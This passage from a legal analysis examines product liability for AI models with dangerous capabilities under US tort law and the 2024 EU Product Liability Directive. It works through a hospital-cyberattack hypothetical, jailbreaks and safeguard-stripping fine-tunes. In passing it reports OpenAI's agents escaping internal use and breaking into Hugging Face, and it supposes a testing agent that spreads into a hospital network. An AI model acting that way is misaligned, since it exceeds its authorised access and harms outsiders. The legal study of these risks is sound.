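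She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court case in which the Lyft app had allegedly distracted a driver before he hit the plaintiff. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not any idea it conveyed. Courts elsewhere have split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California state court said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims about particular features of several platforms.

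Commentators disagree about whether *Garcia* decided the product question. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question "remained open". Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports a finding that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design. The wording of the order supports Winston & Strawn's reading. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but she made no such reservation about the app being a product.

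The ruling covers one app on the facts alleged and does not bind other courts, so it is narrower than the title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* might suggest. The case settled before the judge reached the merits, so she never had to sort the evidence into design and content. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

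The distinction between design and content matters for dangerous capabilities. If a model explains to a novice how to make a pathogen, the harm comes through information, and the developer will cite cases like *Winter*. The victims would need to base their claim on a missing safeguard, as Garcia did. A model that breaks into a network is easier to treat as a product, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading what it writes. In the hospital case, P's service carried out the attack itself.

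Sharkey would avoid much of this argument. She thinks the distinction between products and services originally protected professionals such as doctors and architects, who exercise judgement for individual clients, and that it fits AI poorly. She would let a product liability claim proceed when it concerns a risk of grave, widespread harm to society. That would cover most dangerous capabilities, but whether an AI model counts as a product would then depend on the size of the risk. A court could reach most of the same results by asking whether the harm came from how the software worked.

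### Rulings since *Garcia*

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve suits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion behind the order, which discussed eight of them. Five of the eight concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. Despite the proceeding's title, putting the suits before one judge does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

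A federal ruling in April was also procedural. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg let a suit continue alongside related state proceedings. The suit concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. Its claims include strict liability, but the judge decided only whether the federal case should wait.

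On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of any content on the platform. This supports the distinction in *Garcia* more strongly than another ruling on a complaint would, because a jury had heard the evidence. But Meta expects to win on appeal, and a recommendation feed differs from a model that writes its own answers.

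The suits closest to a capability case concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling could show whether *Garcia*'s reasoning extends to cases where the user sets out to hurt other people. A survey of AI litigation on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, expected rulings in late 2026 that could dispose of some of the AI product cases.

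### Was there a sale?

Section 402A applies to businesses that sell products. The 1998 volume also covers businesses that distribute products commercially in other ways, such as leasing them or giving them away to promote other commercial activity. Florida's Supreme Court had already extended strict liability to commercial lessors in 1994.

A developer that charges for access to a hosted model looks like a lessor, since the customer pays to use something the developer keeps. D would therefore have trouble arguing that it never sold P anything. Offering the model for free wouldn't necessarily help. A company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service is arguably promoting a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for other researchers, with nothing to sell, has a much better defence.

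If criminals steal D's weights and attack the hospital with them, D has not distributed anything. The same is true if D's model escapes while D is using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The victims would need another claim, usually negligence. This is a serious gap for dangerous capabilities, because a developer's most capable model may be one it has not released.

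### Is a dangerous capability a defect?

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

**Manufacturing defects.** Sharkey gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was. AI models rarely have this kind of defect, because every copy of a model has the same parameters. The clearest equivalent would be a mistake at release, such as supplying one customer with a test version that lacked the usual filters, because that copy would depart from the intended design.

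The patients might argue that D's published threshold is the intended design and that the model departs from it by having the capability. That argument would fail under a framework like OpenAI's, because crossing a threshold does not mean something went wrong in production. They would have a better argument if D had written that its model must refuse unauthorised attacks and the model helped U anyway. But all copies would share that weakness, so a court would probably treat it as a design problem. Treating it as a manufacturing defect would make developers strictly liable for every successful jailbreak.

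**Design.** Most courts apply the risk-utility test, which compares a design's risks with its benefits. The 1998 volume also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted this requirement. California is especially favourable to plaintiffs because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

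Suppose P's service has a 6% chance each year of helping somebody attack a hospital, and such an attack would cause $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $3 million a year. P could require customers to prove that they control the network they want to test. This check would cost $1 million a year, including lost business, and cut the chance to 1%, which would reduce the expected harm to $500,000. The service is defective without the check, because the check would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year and cost only $1 million.

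P could eliminate the remaining risk by removing the model's ability to attack networks. Suppose this would prevent $500,000 of harm but destroy a service worth $10 million a year to its customers. On these figures, the model is defective because it lacks the safeguard, not because it can attack networks.

The result could differ for an ability with few legitimate uses, such as replacing the experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, because honest users would lose much less if it were removed. The 1998 volume allows that a product might be defective even without an alternative design if it is very dangerous and has very little value. But a general-purpose model has many other uses, so the plaintiff would do better to propose the same model with the ability removed or blocked. A developer that already sells the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and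 Mythos, can hardly deny that a more restricted version is feasible, but it can argue that approved security researchers need the less restricted one.

Under section 4 of the 1998 volume, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule was meant to reduce. If a legislature prohibited the sale of models that can attack hospitals unaided, a model with that ability would be defective even if its benefits were large. Crossing a threshold that only the developer has set does not make a model defective under this section.

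Some courts also use the older consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test for design claims in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). The test does not fit a criminal's use of a hacking tool well. U bought a service that finds and confirms weaknesses, and it found and confirmed the hospital's. The patients did not expect the attack, but they were not the consumers. The test better suits an accident, such as the alleged hacking of a fitness-class booking system by the Australian's agent, because people who ask an assistant to book a class don't expect it to break into anything.

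**Warnings.** A missing warning matters only if somebody would have acted on it. Garcia's warning claim survived because she said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The court did not require her to show a history of following warnings. The patients cannot argue that a warning would have stopped U, who wanted to attack the hospital. They could argue that P would have checked U's authority if D had warned it about this kind of misuse, but D would reply that P was selling a hacking service and already knew the risk.

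A manufacturer can also have a duty to warn after the sale. Sharkey argues that developers therefore cannot ignore dangers that appear once people use a model, even if they tested it before release and wrote up the results. If D discovers a jailbreak that works on P's service, it may have to tell P. If D hosts the model, the patients will also ask why D didn't fix the problem.

### Judging the product or the company

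Design and warning claims are much closer to negligence than the name "strict product liability" suggests. Sharkey calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected" but still prefers product liability because it lets a court focus on the defects in an AI product instead of the often opaque practices of the company that made it. A plaintiff who can show that a known filter would have stopped an attack may not need to find out which manager decided to leave it out.

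Sharkey's other main argument is that lawsuits produce information about risks. She compares AI with medicines, whose makers must submit trial evidence before approval but still discover new dangers once a larger and more varied population takes the drugs. The Food and Drug Administration has limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, and lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to look for problems and report them. She would combine lawsuits over AI with safety review before release. The argument is persuasive for frequent, small-scale harms, but lawsuits would reveal less about the risk of a biological attack that has never happened, since there are no earlier victims to sue.

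Ramakrishnan's argument from external benefits is weaker against a risk-utility test than against Weil's proposed strict liability, because courts applying the test also weigh benefits. The law professor Bryan Choi favours negligence because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. His view seems right when the failure was something the company did, such as giving access to a customer it had reason to distrust, and the model itself is hard to fault.

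Plaintiffs do not have to choose between product liability and negligence at the start. Garcia claimed both, and the court let both go forward. The product claim is likely to be more useful when a competitor already has a safer design. Negligence is more useful when there was no sale or when the most important evidence is about the developer's conduct.

### When the model is a component

P's security service contains D's model and whatever P has added. As the maker of the finished service, P can be strictly liable for a defect in the model even if P could not reasonably have found it. The patients may still want to sue D, particularly if P cannot pay.

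Section 5 of the 1998 volume makes a component supplier liable if the component is defective and causes harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration makes that product defective and causes harm. A supplier that only sells a sound component is not liable when its customer uses it dangerously. This rule helps developers of general-purpose models, because they cannot be experts in every product their customers build.

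Google was the upstream company in *Garcia*. The founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. Garcia alleged that Google had initially built the model underlying the Character.AI app. Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app and that the app contained none of Google's proprietary parts.

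The court rejected part of Garcia's theory, reasoning that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided cloud computing and specialised chips without which the app could not have existed. The court let the claim continue because these allegations, if true, could show substantial participation.

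The part of *Garcia* about computing power is not very convincing. Every large AI product needs computing power, but supplying it does not mean that a cloud provider helps design the products it hosts. The court itself cited a case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough to make a company liable for them. *Garcia* is better authority against a developer that supplied a model and helped build the product around it than against a company that rented out machines.

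Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires that Google actually knew of Character Technologies' wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. She alleged that Google's own research had revealed LaMDA's dangers, and the court thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The court also noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a platform that offers everyone the same services. In the hospital case, it would probably not be enough that D knew the model could attack networks. The patients would have a stronger claim if D had examined P's service, seen that it attacked networks without checking who owned them, and kept helping P to run it.

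D can be liable for defects in its own model, but its liability for what P adds is more limited. The main California case is *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). Patrick O'Neil served on a warship in the 1960s and died decades later of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. His family sued the companies that made the ship's pumps and valves, but the asbestos that reached him came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies supplied. California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. The pump and valve makers were not liable merely because they could foresee what others would add.

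Sharkey relies on a similar asbestos case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court accepted that the maker of "bare metal" equipment could have a duty to warn about parts added later. She infers that a manufacturer can be liable for other people's changes if it had reason to expect them. Her example is an image generator that people fine-tune on child sexual abuse material.

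This goes further than *DeVries*, where the Court refused to rely on foreseeability alone. It imposed a duty to warn only where the product requires the added part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to think that users will realise the danger. An image generator does not require training on abuse material, and people who train it that way do so knowingly. The decision also applies only to maritime law, so state courts do not have to follow it.

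### When P changes the model

Section 402A applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change in the condition in which it was sold. States disagree about changes the manufacturer could have foreseen. Many hold the manufacturer liable despite such changes, but New York has been stricter with plaintiffs.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker's hand was injured after passing through a hole that the employer had cut in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make a particular product. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for defective design, although there was evidence that it had known about the employer's modification. The court said a manufacturer did not have to design safety features that nobody could defeat. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court added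 that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a safety device.

The effect on D depends on what P did to the model.

Suppose first that P only wrote instructions telling the model to act as a security tester. D could not call this a substantial alteration, because customers are supposed to give a general-purpose model instructions. The patients would still have to prove that the model was defective. If U made an obviously criminal request that a feasible filter would have blocked, the patients could argue that D should have included the filter. Their case would be harder if P had told the model that every customer owned the network it wanted to test. D would argue that P, unlike the model, had a way to check this. The missing check would then be a defect in P's service, and D would be liable for it only if D had substantially participated in building that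 service.

Suppose P fine-tuned the model on examples of network intrusions, within the range that D's documentation allowed. D had invited this kind of change, so it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that P had altered the product. If such ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakened the model's safety training, and D could have built safeguards that survived it, the patients could argue that the model was defective for a use that D recommended.

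D would answer that the dangerous ability came from P's data. The parties could test this by giving the same task to the model D supplied and to P's fine-tuned version. If only P's version could carry out the attack, *O'Neil* would help D. The patients would then need evidence that D had substantially participated in the fine-tuning, perhaps by selecting the data or evaluating the result. It is less clear whether D would be participating if it only ran a standard fine-tuning service on its own computers. The court's treatment of Google's cloud services would help the patients on this point, and the car-seat case would help D.

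If P deliberately removed the safeguards, it would resemble the employer that cut through the gate in *Robinson*, and D would have a strong defence to a design claim in New York. In other states, the patients could argue that D should have foreseen the change, especially if D had published the weights and people regularly removed the safeguards from similar models. The patients would still need to say what D should have done instead. If no known safeguard could survive P's changes, the only safer choice might have been to keep the weights private and host the model. A court would then have to decide whether a hosted model is an alternative design or a different product.

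The defence is weaker if D made the safeguards removable. *Robinson* left room for liability when a manufacturer deliberately designs a product for use without a safety feature. New York's highest court allowed such a claim in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a detachable guard. If D switched off its filters because P was an approved customer, D could not blame P for removing them. The patients would ask whether it was reasonable for D to offer a version without filters to a company like P.

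### Losses without physical injury

Product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss, even when the product is clearly defective. This limit is known as the economic-loss rule. The patients can claim medical costs and lost wages because those follow from their injuries. P could not use product liability to recover profits it lost through the poor performance of D's model.

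The hospital would fall in between. If the attack destroyed medical equipment, the hospital could claim for the damage and probably for income lost as a result. If it only had to cancel appointments while its systems were down, it would have much more difficulty recovering its losses. A claim for deleted or encrypted data would be harder still, because a court would first have to decide whether losing the data counts as damage to property.

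Some states also restrict claims for psychological harm. In *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling platform's design had caused addiction, because it read New York law as requiring physical injury for product liability. For cyberattacks, the bigger problem is recovering financial losses. An attack that shut down a payment network for a week might cost far more than the $50 million in the hospital case, but if it injured nobody and damaged no property, most victims would probably recover nothing under product liability.

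## Product liability in the European Union from December 2026

If the hospital were in the European Union, its patients could avoid the American dispute over whether software is a product, because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly covers software. It requires manufacturers to pay for deaths, injuries and some other losses caused by their defective products, even if they took all reasonable care. Member states must put the directive's rules into their own law, and Article 3 forbids them, with a few exceptions, to give victims more or less protection than the directive provides.

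In the hospital case, suppose D is an American company and P is a European one that started selling its security service in the EU in 2027.

### Start date and national laws

The directive applies to products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 made it a day earlier. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which therefore covers a model that European customers were already using in November 2026.

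A large enough update might change that. Under recitals 39 and 40 of the final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret a directive's articles.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and most were slow. In June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only about a third had published draft bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the position with less than four months to go:

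| Stage in about August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

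Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn. The delays matter because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If Spain missed the deadline, patients there would have to sue D and P under existing Spanish law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Models, information and open weights

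Recital 13 lists AI systems among the kinds of software that count as products, whether customers install the software or use it over a network. D therefore cannot avoid the product liability rules by calling access to its hosted model a service.

D has a slightly better argument about the model itself. The European Parliament and Council describe providers of AI *systems* as manufacturers, and the EU's AI Act distinguishes a system from the general-purpose model inside it. Recital 13 also excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and a developer that publishes its model's weights might compare them to source code. That comparison is weak once somebody runs the model, because the harm then comes from running software. Article 4 also defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it, so D's model would at least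 be a component of P's service.

As in the United States, the exclusion of information is a bigger obstacle when a model explains to a novice how to make a pathogen. Neither the articles nor the recitals settle whether such a claim concerns the information or the software that produced it, so claims over cyberattacks look safer than claims over biological advice.

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for other researchers would normally be exempt. A company that gives its model away might not be, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. Under recital 14, supplying software in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If P built its service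 on the university's model, P, not the university, would be liable for defects in the model.

### The safety that the public can expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and any ability to learn after release.

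This test suits the patients better than the American consumer-expectations test, because recital 30 refers to the expectations of the public at large. It therefore doesn't matter that U was the customer and the patients never used the service. The patients also don't have to propose a reasonable alternative design, although evidence that a cheap check would have stopped the attack would still help them. Under Article 7(3), they could not prove a defect merely by showing that a better product exists. Warnings give D and P little protection, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

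The patients' hardest question is whether the public can expect an AI product to resist criminals who want to use it against others. Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to some kinds of misuse, but its examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use as what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". U's attack was predictable but not lawful, so D and P would argue that they did not have to design for it.

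The patients can reply that Recital 46 discusses obvious malfunctions, so its reference to lawful behaviour may not limit the general test in Article 7. They can also cite Recital 55, which covers liability where a criminal exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity, so a product can be defective because it fails to withstand a crime. However, in that example the criminal attacks the product itself, while U used P's service to attack somebody else. A court could reasonably extend the idea to a service sold for breaking into networks, since the danger to outsiders is obvious, but the text does not require it to.

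A breach of safety law would be a firmer basis for the claim. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. If D skipped the required evaluation, the patients could argue that its model lacked the safety required by law. D would dispute that a duty to evaluate a model is a product safety requirement, and the patients would have to show that this duty protects people against the kind of injury they suffered.

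As in the United States, crossing D's own published threshold would not be enough, because the threshold is not law. But if D had told customers that its model would refuse unauthorised attacks, a court could treat that promise as part of how D presented the product.

The patients have a much easier claim in the alternative version of the hospital case, where an honest user asks the agent to test the user's own network and the agent spreads to the hospital. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court could go straight to whether people expect a testing tool to break into a hospital.

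### Manufacturers, component makers and importers

P is the manufacturer of the finished service. Article 8 extends its liability to defective components that it built in or agreed to include, so P cannot defend itself against the patients by blaming D's model.

D is liable as a component manufacturer if its model was defective and made P's service defective. Both conditions must be met, as under the American component rule. The patients can sue D and P together.

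Because D is outside the EU, the patients may also be able to sue the model's importer or D's authorised representative, somebody in the EU with a written mandate to act for D on specified tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative before they enter the EU market. That representative seems to fit the directive's definition, and may therefore owe damages for a product it did not design and cannot fix. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, liability can pass to a company that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch, but a hosted model doesn't need any of these.

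A distributor is normally liable only if a victim asks it to identify its own supplier or a responsible company in the EU and it fails to do so within a month. A marketplace that only resells access to models could therefore avoid liability by naming one of them in time.

U is none of these things. The patients can sue U for its deliberate wrongdoing under national law, but not under the directive.

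### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Article 8(2) adds another possible defendant, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The law treats that person as the manufacturer of the modified product. To decide whether a modification is substantial, a court looks first to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the modification has to meet both of these conditions:

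- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product riskier, or makes it dangerous in a new or different way.

Suppose P downloads D's weights and fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing to attack networks. This clearly increases the risk, so the second condition is met. Whether the first is met depends partly on what D wrote in its risk assessment. If D assumed that its safeguards would hold, P's change was unforeseen and P becomes a manufacturer of the model. But the change may not count as substantial if D predicted that customers would remove the safeguards.

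This result is odd because a more thorough risk assessment could keep a customer from becoming liable for a dangerous change. It matters less in the hospital case, where P is already liable as the manufacturer of the finished service. It would matter more for a business that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishes the result without building anything around it.

Under Article 4, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. According to Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by leaving it technically possible, and a court might apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning. D probably kept control if P fine-tuned the model through a service that D ran and approved, but probably not if P removed safeguards from downloaded weights in breach of the licence.

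#### The AI Act's one-third guideline

A separate rule in the AI Act determines whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider", with duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only its own changes and new training data.

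Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly, and that the one-third threshold is an indicative criterion. The guidelines set fallback thresholds for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original developer used. The Commission assesses significance case by case, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Under a different rule for complete AI systems, someone who modifies a system may become its provider if the change makes it high-risk, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

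The one-third guideline can diverge from the liability rule. Suppose D trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, so that the guideline figure is 10²⁵. P's fine-tune uses 10²¹, one ten-thousandth of that figure, which is far below the level at which the Commission's guideline would make P the provider of a new model.

But a small amount of training can have a large effect on safety. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken a developer's safeguards even by accident, and P weakened them on purpose. If the model refused to attack hospitals before the fine-tune and now agrees to, its performance has changed and the risk has increased. If D had not foreseen the change, both conditions for a substantial modification are met. Neither condition depends on the amount of computing power used.

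Under Article 4, courts look to safety law first, so P would have some basis for arguing that the AI Act is the relevant product safety law and that its one-third threshold should also settle liability. But the threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, and paragraph 7 limits them to the AI Act and expressly excludes laws on liability. The threshold is also meant for deciding who must document a model, so a court has good reason to disregard it when deciding who must compensate a patient.

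### Evidence and presumptions

The patients have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. On their own, they would struggle to find out what D knew about the model or how P's fine-tuning had changed it, but Article 9 requires a defendant to hand over relevant evidence once the patients have shown that their claim is plausible.

The patients could ask D for the results of its tests on network attacks, and ask P for its training data and logs of U's requests. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document. Recital 42 allows courts to make a defendant compile new documents from the evidence it holds. Reed Smith expects these rules to be a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. It adds that many member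 states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers.

Article 9 concerns evidence that a *defendant* holds. If the patients sued only P, they would have to rely on other national rules to obtain D's test results. That gives them a reason to sue D even if P can pay the whole claim.

Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
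- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage that occurred.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

U's attack was not an obvious malfunction, because the service did what U asked. An agent that breaks into a hospital while testing a different network looks much more like a malfunction.

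Once the patients have established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused their injuries if they are of a kind it typically causes. For a new kind of AI attack, there may be few earlier cases to show what is typical.

Article 10(4) contains the presumption most useful to the patients. It applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimants show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and under it claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show excessive difficulty. If D's logs did not show why the model had acted contrary to its safety training, the patients could still succeed on evidence that a defect was the likely reason.

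The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They concern facts that are hard to prove, such as whether the fine-tune weakened a safeguard. The patients would still have to win the legal argument that the public can expect a model to resist criminals.

National laws may differ on Article 10(4), even though the directive requires uniformity. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the article easier to use. Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly permits this and expects that courts may have to decide.

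### The defences open to D and P

#### A defect that arose later

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within its control.

Suppose D's model was safe in January, but an update in March weakened its filters and U attacked in April. If D hosts the model, the defence that the defect appeared later fails. It also fails if attackers discovered a new kind of jailbreak and D did not supply an update needed to keep the model safe. But if P removed the safeguards from downloaded weights without D's consent, D can argue that the defect appeared later and outside its control.

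A developer that publishes weights and later releases a safer version is an intermediate case. Article 4 treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control, so the developer may not be able to claim that it gave up control by publishing the weights. But it cannot make anyone install the new version, and recital 51 excludes liability when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model is more exposed to liability than one that publishes it, as under the American rules on dangerous activities.

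#### A fault in the finished product

D has a separate defence as a component maker if the defect in P's service came from the service's design or from instructions that P gave D. If the only problem was that P never checked who owned the target network, D should succeed, because a general-purpose model cannot easily verify ownership. If a simple jailbreak also worked on D's model, D's own component was defective and the defence is much weaker.

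P might try a related defence, under which someone who modifies a product is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. P would argue that it changed how the model searches for weaknesses, while U exploited an old flaw in how D's model handles long conversations. The defence could protect a company that only fine-tuned the model and passed it on, but it should not protect P, because P sold a finished service and is liable for the components inside it.

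#### The state of knowledge

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is objective, and Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so D's own ignorance is no excuse. The relevant time can include the whole period the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts a model for two years therefore has to take account of discoveries made during those two years.

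This defence may help developers less than they would like. It covers flaws that could not have been discovered, but not discoverable flaws that nobody knew how to fix. Developers generally know that some jailbreaks will succeed, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra measured how often they did. A developer that knows this would have to show that the particular flaw differed in kind from those it had already found.

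Member states can restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. The outcome of a claim over the same undiscoverable flaw could therefore depend on which country's law applies.

#### Products that never reached the market

A defendant is not liable if it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. This protects D if thieves steal its weights. It might also protect P if P sold its service only outside the EU and U used it from abroad to attack a European hospital, even though the injuries happened in Europe.

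The directive can cover internal use, whereas American product liability usually requires some kind of commercial distribution. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the EU. A developer that ran an unreleased model for its own business in Europe could therefore be liable if the model escaped.

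Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive excuses a defect only if complying with the law caused it, so complying with the AI Act is not a defence in itself.

### Who can recover, and what

Only natural persons have their own claim under the directive, although someone who takes over an injured person's rights can bring that person's claim. The patients would be in a strong position if they proved a defect, but the hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive.

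| Loss from the attack | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Patients' deaths and injuries, medical costs and lost earnings | Yes |
| Patients' psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Patients' pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| Hospital equipment | No |
| Hospital records that U deleted or encrypted | No, because they are professional data |
| Hospital's lost income | No |
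| Publication of patients' records | Not by itself; data protection law may apply |

A health insurer that had paid for treatment could recover the cost if national law or a contract transferred the patients' rights to it. Relatives could also claim for losses from a patient's death or injury where national law allows it. In the United States, by contrast, the hospital might recover for destroyed equipment, and perhaps for the income it lost as a result.

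If both D and P are liable, Article 12 makes each liable to the patients for the full $50 million. D and P cannot limit this liability through their terms of use, and recital 56 rules out national caps on the total, whereas the American scheme for nuclear accidents has one. If neither company can pay, a member state may use a compensation fund but does not have to create one.

U's crime also does not reduce what D or P owes. Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The same rule applies if the hospital had carelessly failed to install security updates, because the hospital is a third party to the patients' claim. A court could reduce a patient's damages only for fault by that patient or someone for whom the patient was responsible. But Article 13 helps the patients only after they have proved that the product was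 defective, and the criminal nature of U's request is most likely to hurt their case when they try to prove the defect.

If P paid the patients, it could seek reimbursement from D under national law, which also determines each company's share. Their contract may affect this claim. The directive specifically allows a small software company to agree with a larger customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement, but D is presumably too big to qualify and would have to rely on ordinary national contract law.

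The patients normally have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Unless they have already sued, their rights expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, which could matter after a biological attack. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

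The hospital would have to sue for its own losses under national law and would usually have to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output or its harmful failure to produce an output.

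## Duty, foreseeability and causation when a user commits a crime

Product liability leaves several cases to negligence law, including a European hospital's own losses and an attack using a model stolen from its American developer. The victims must prove that the defendant was careless. In the hospital case, they must also explain why D or P should pay for a crime that U chose to commit.

### The duty to guard against other people's crimes

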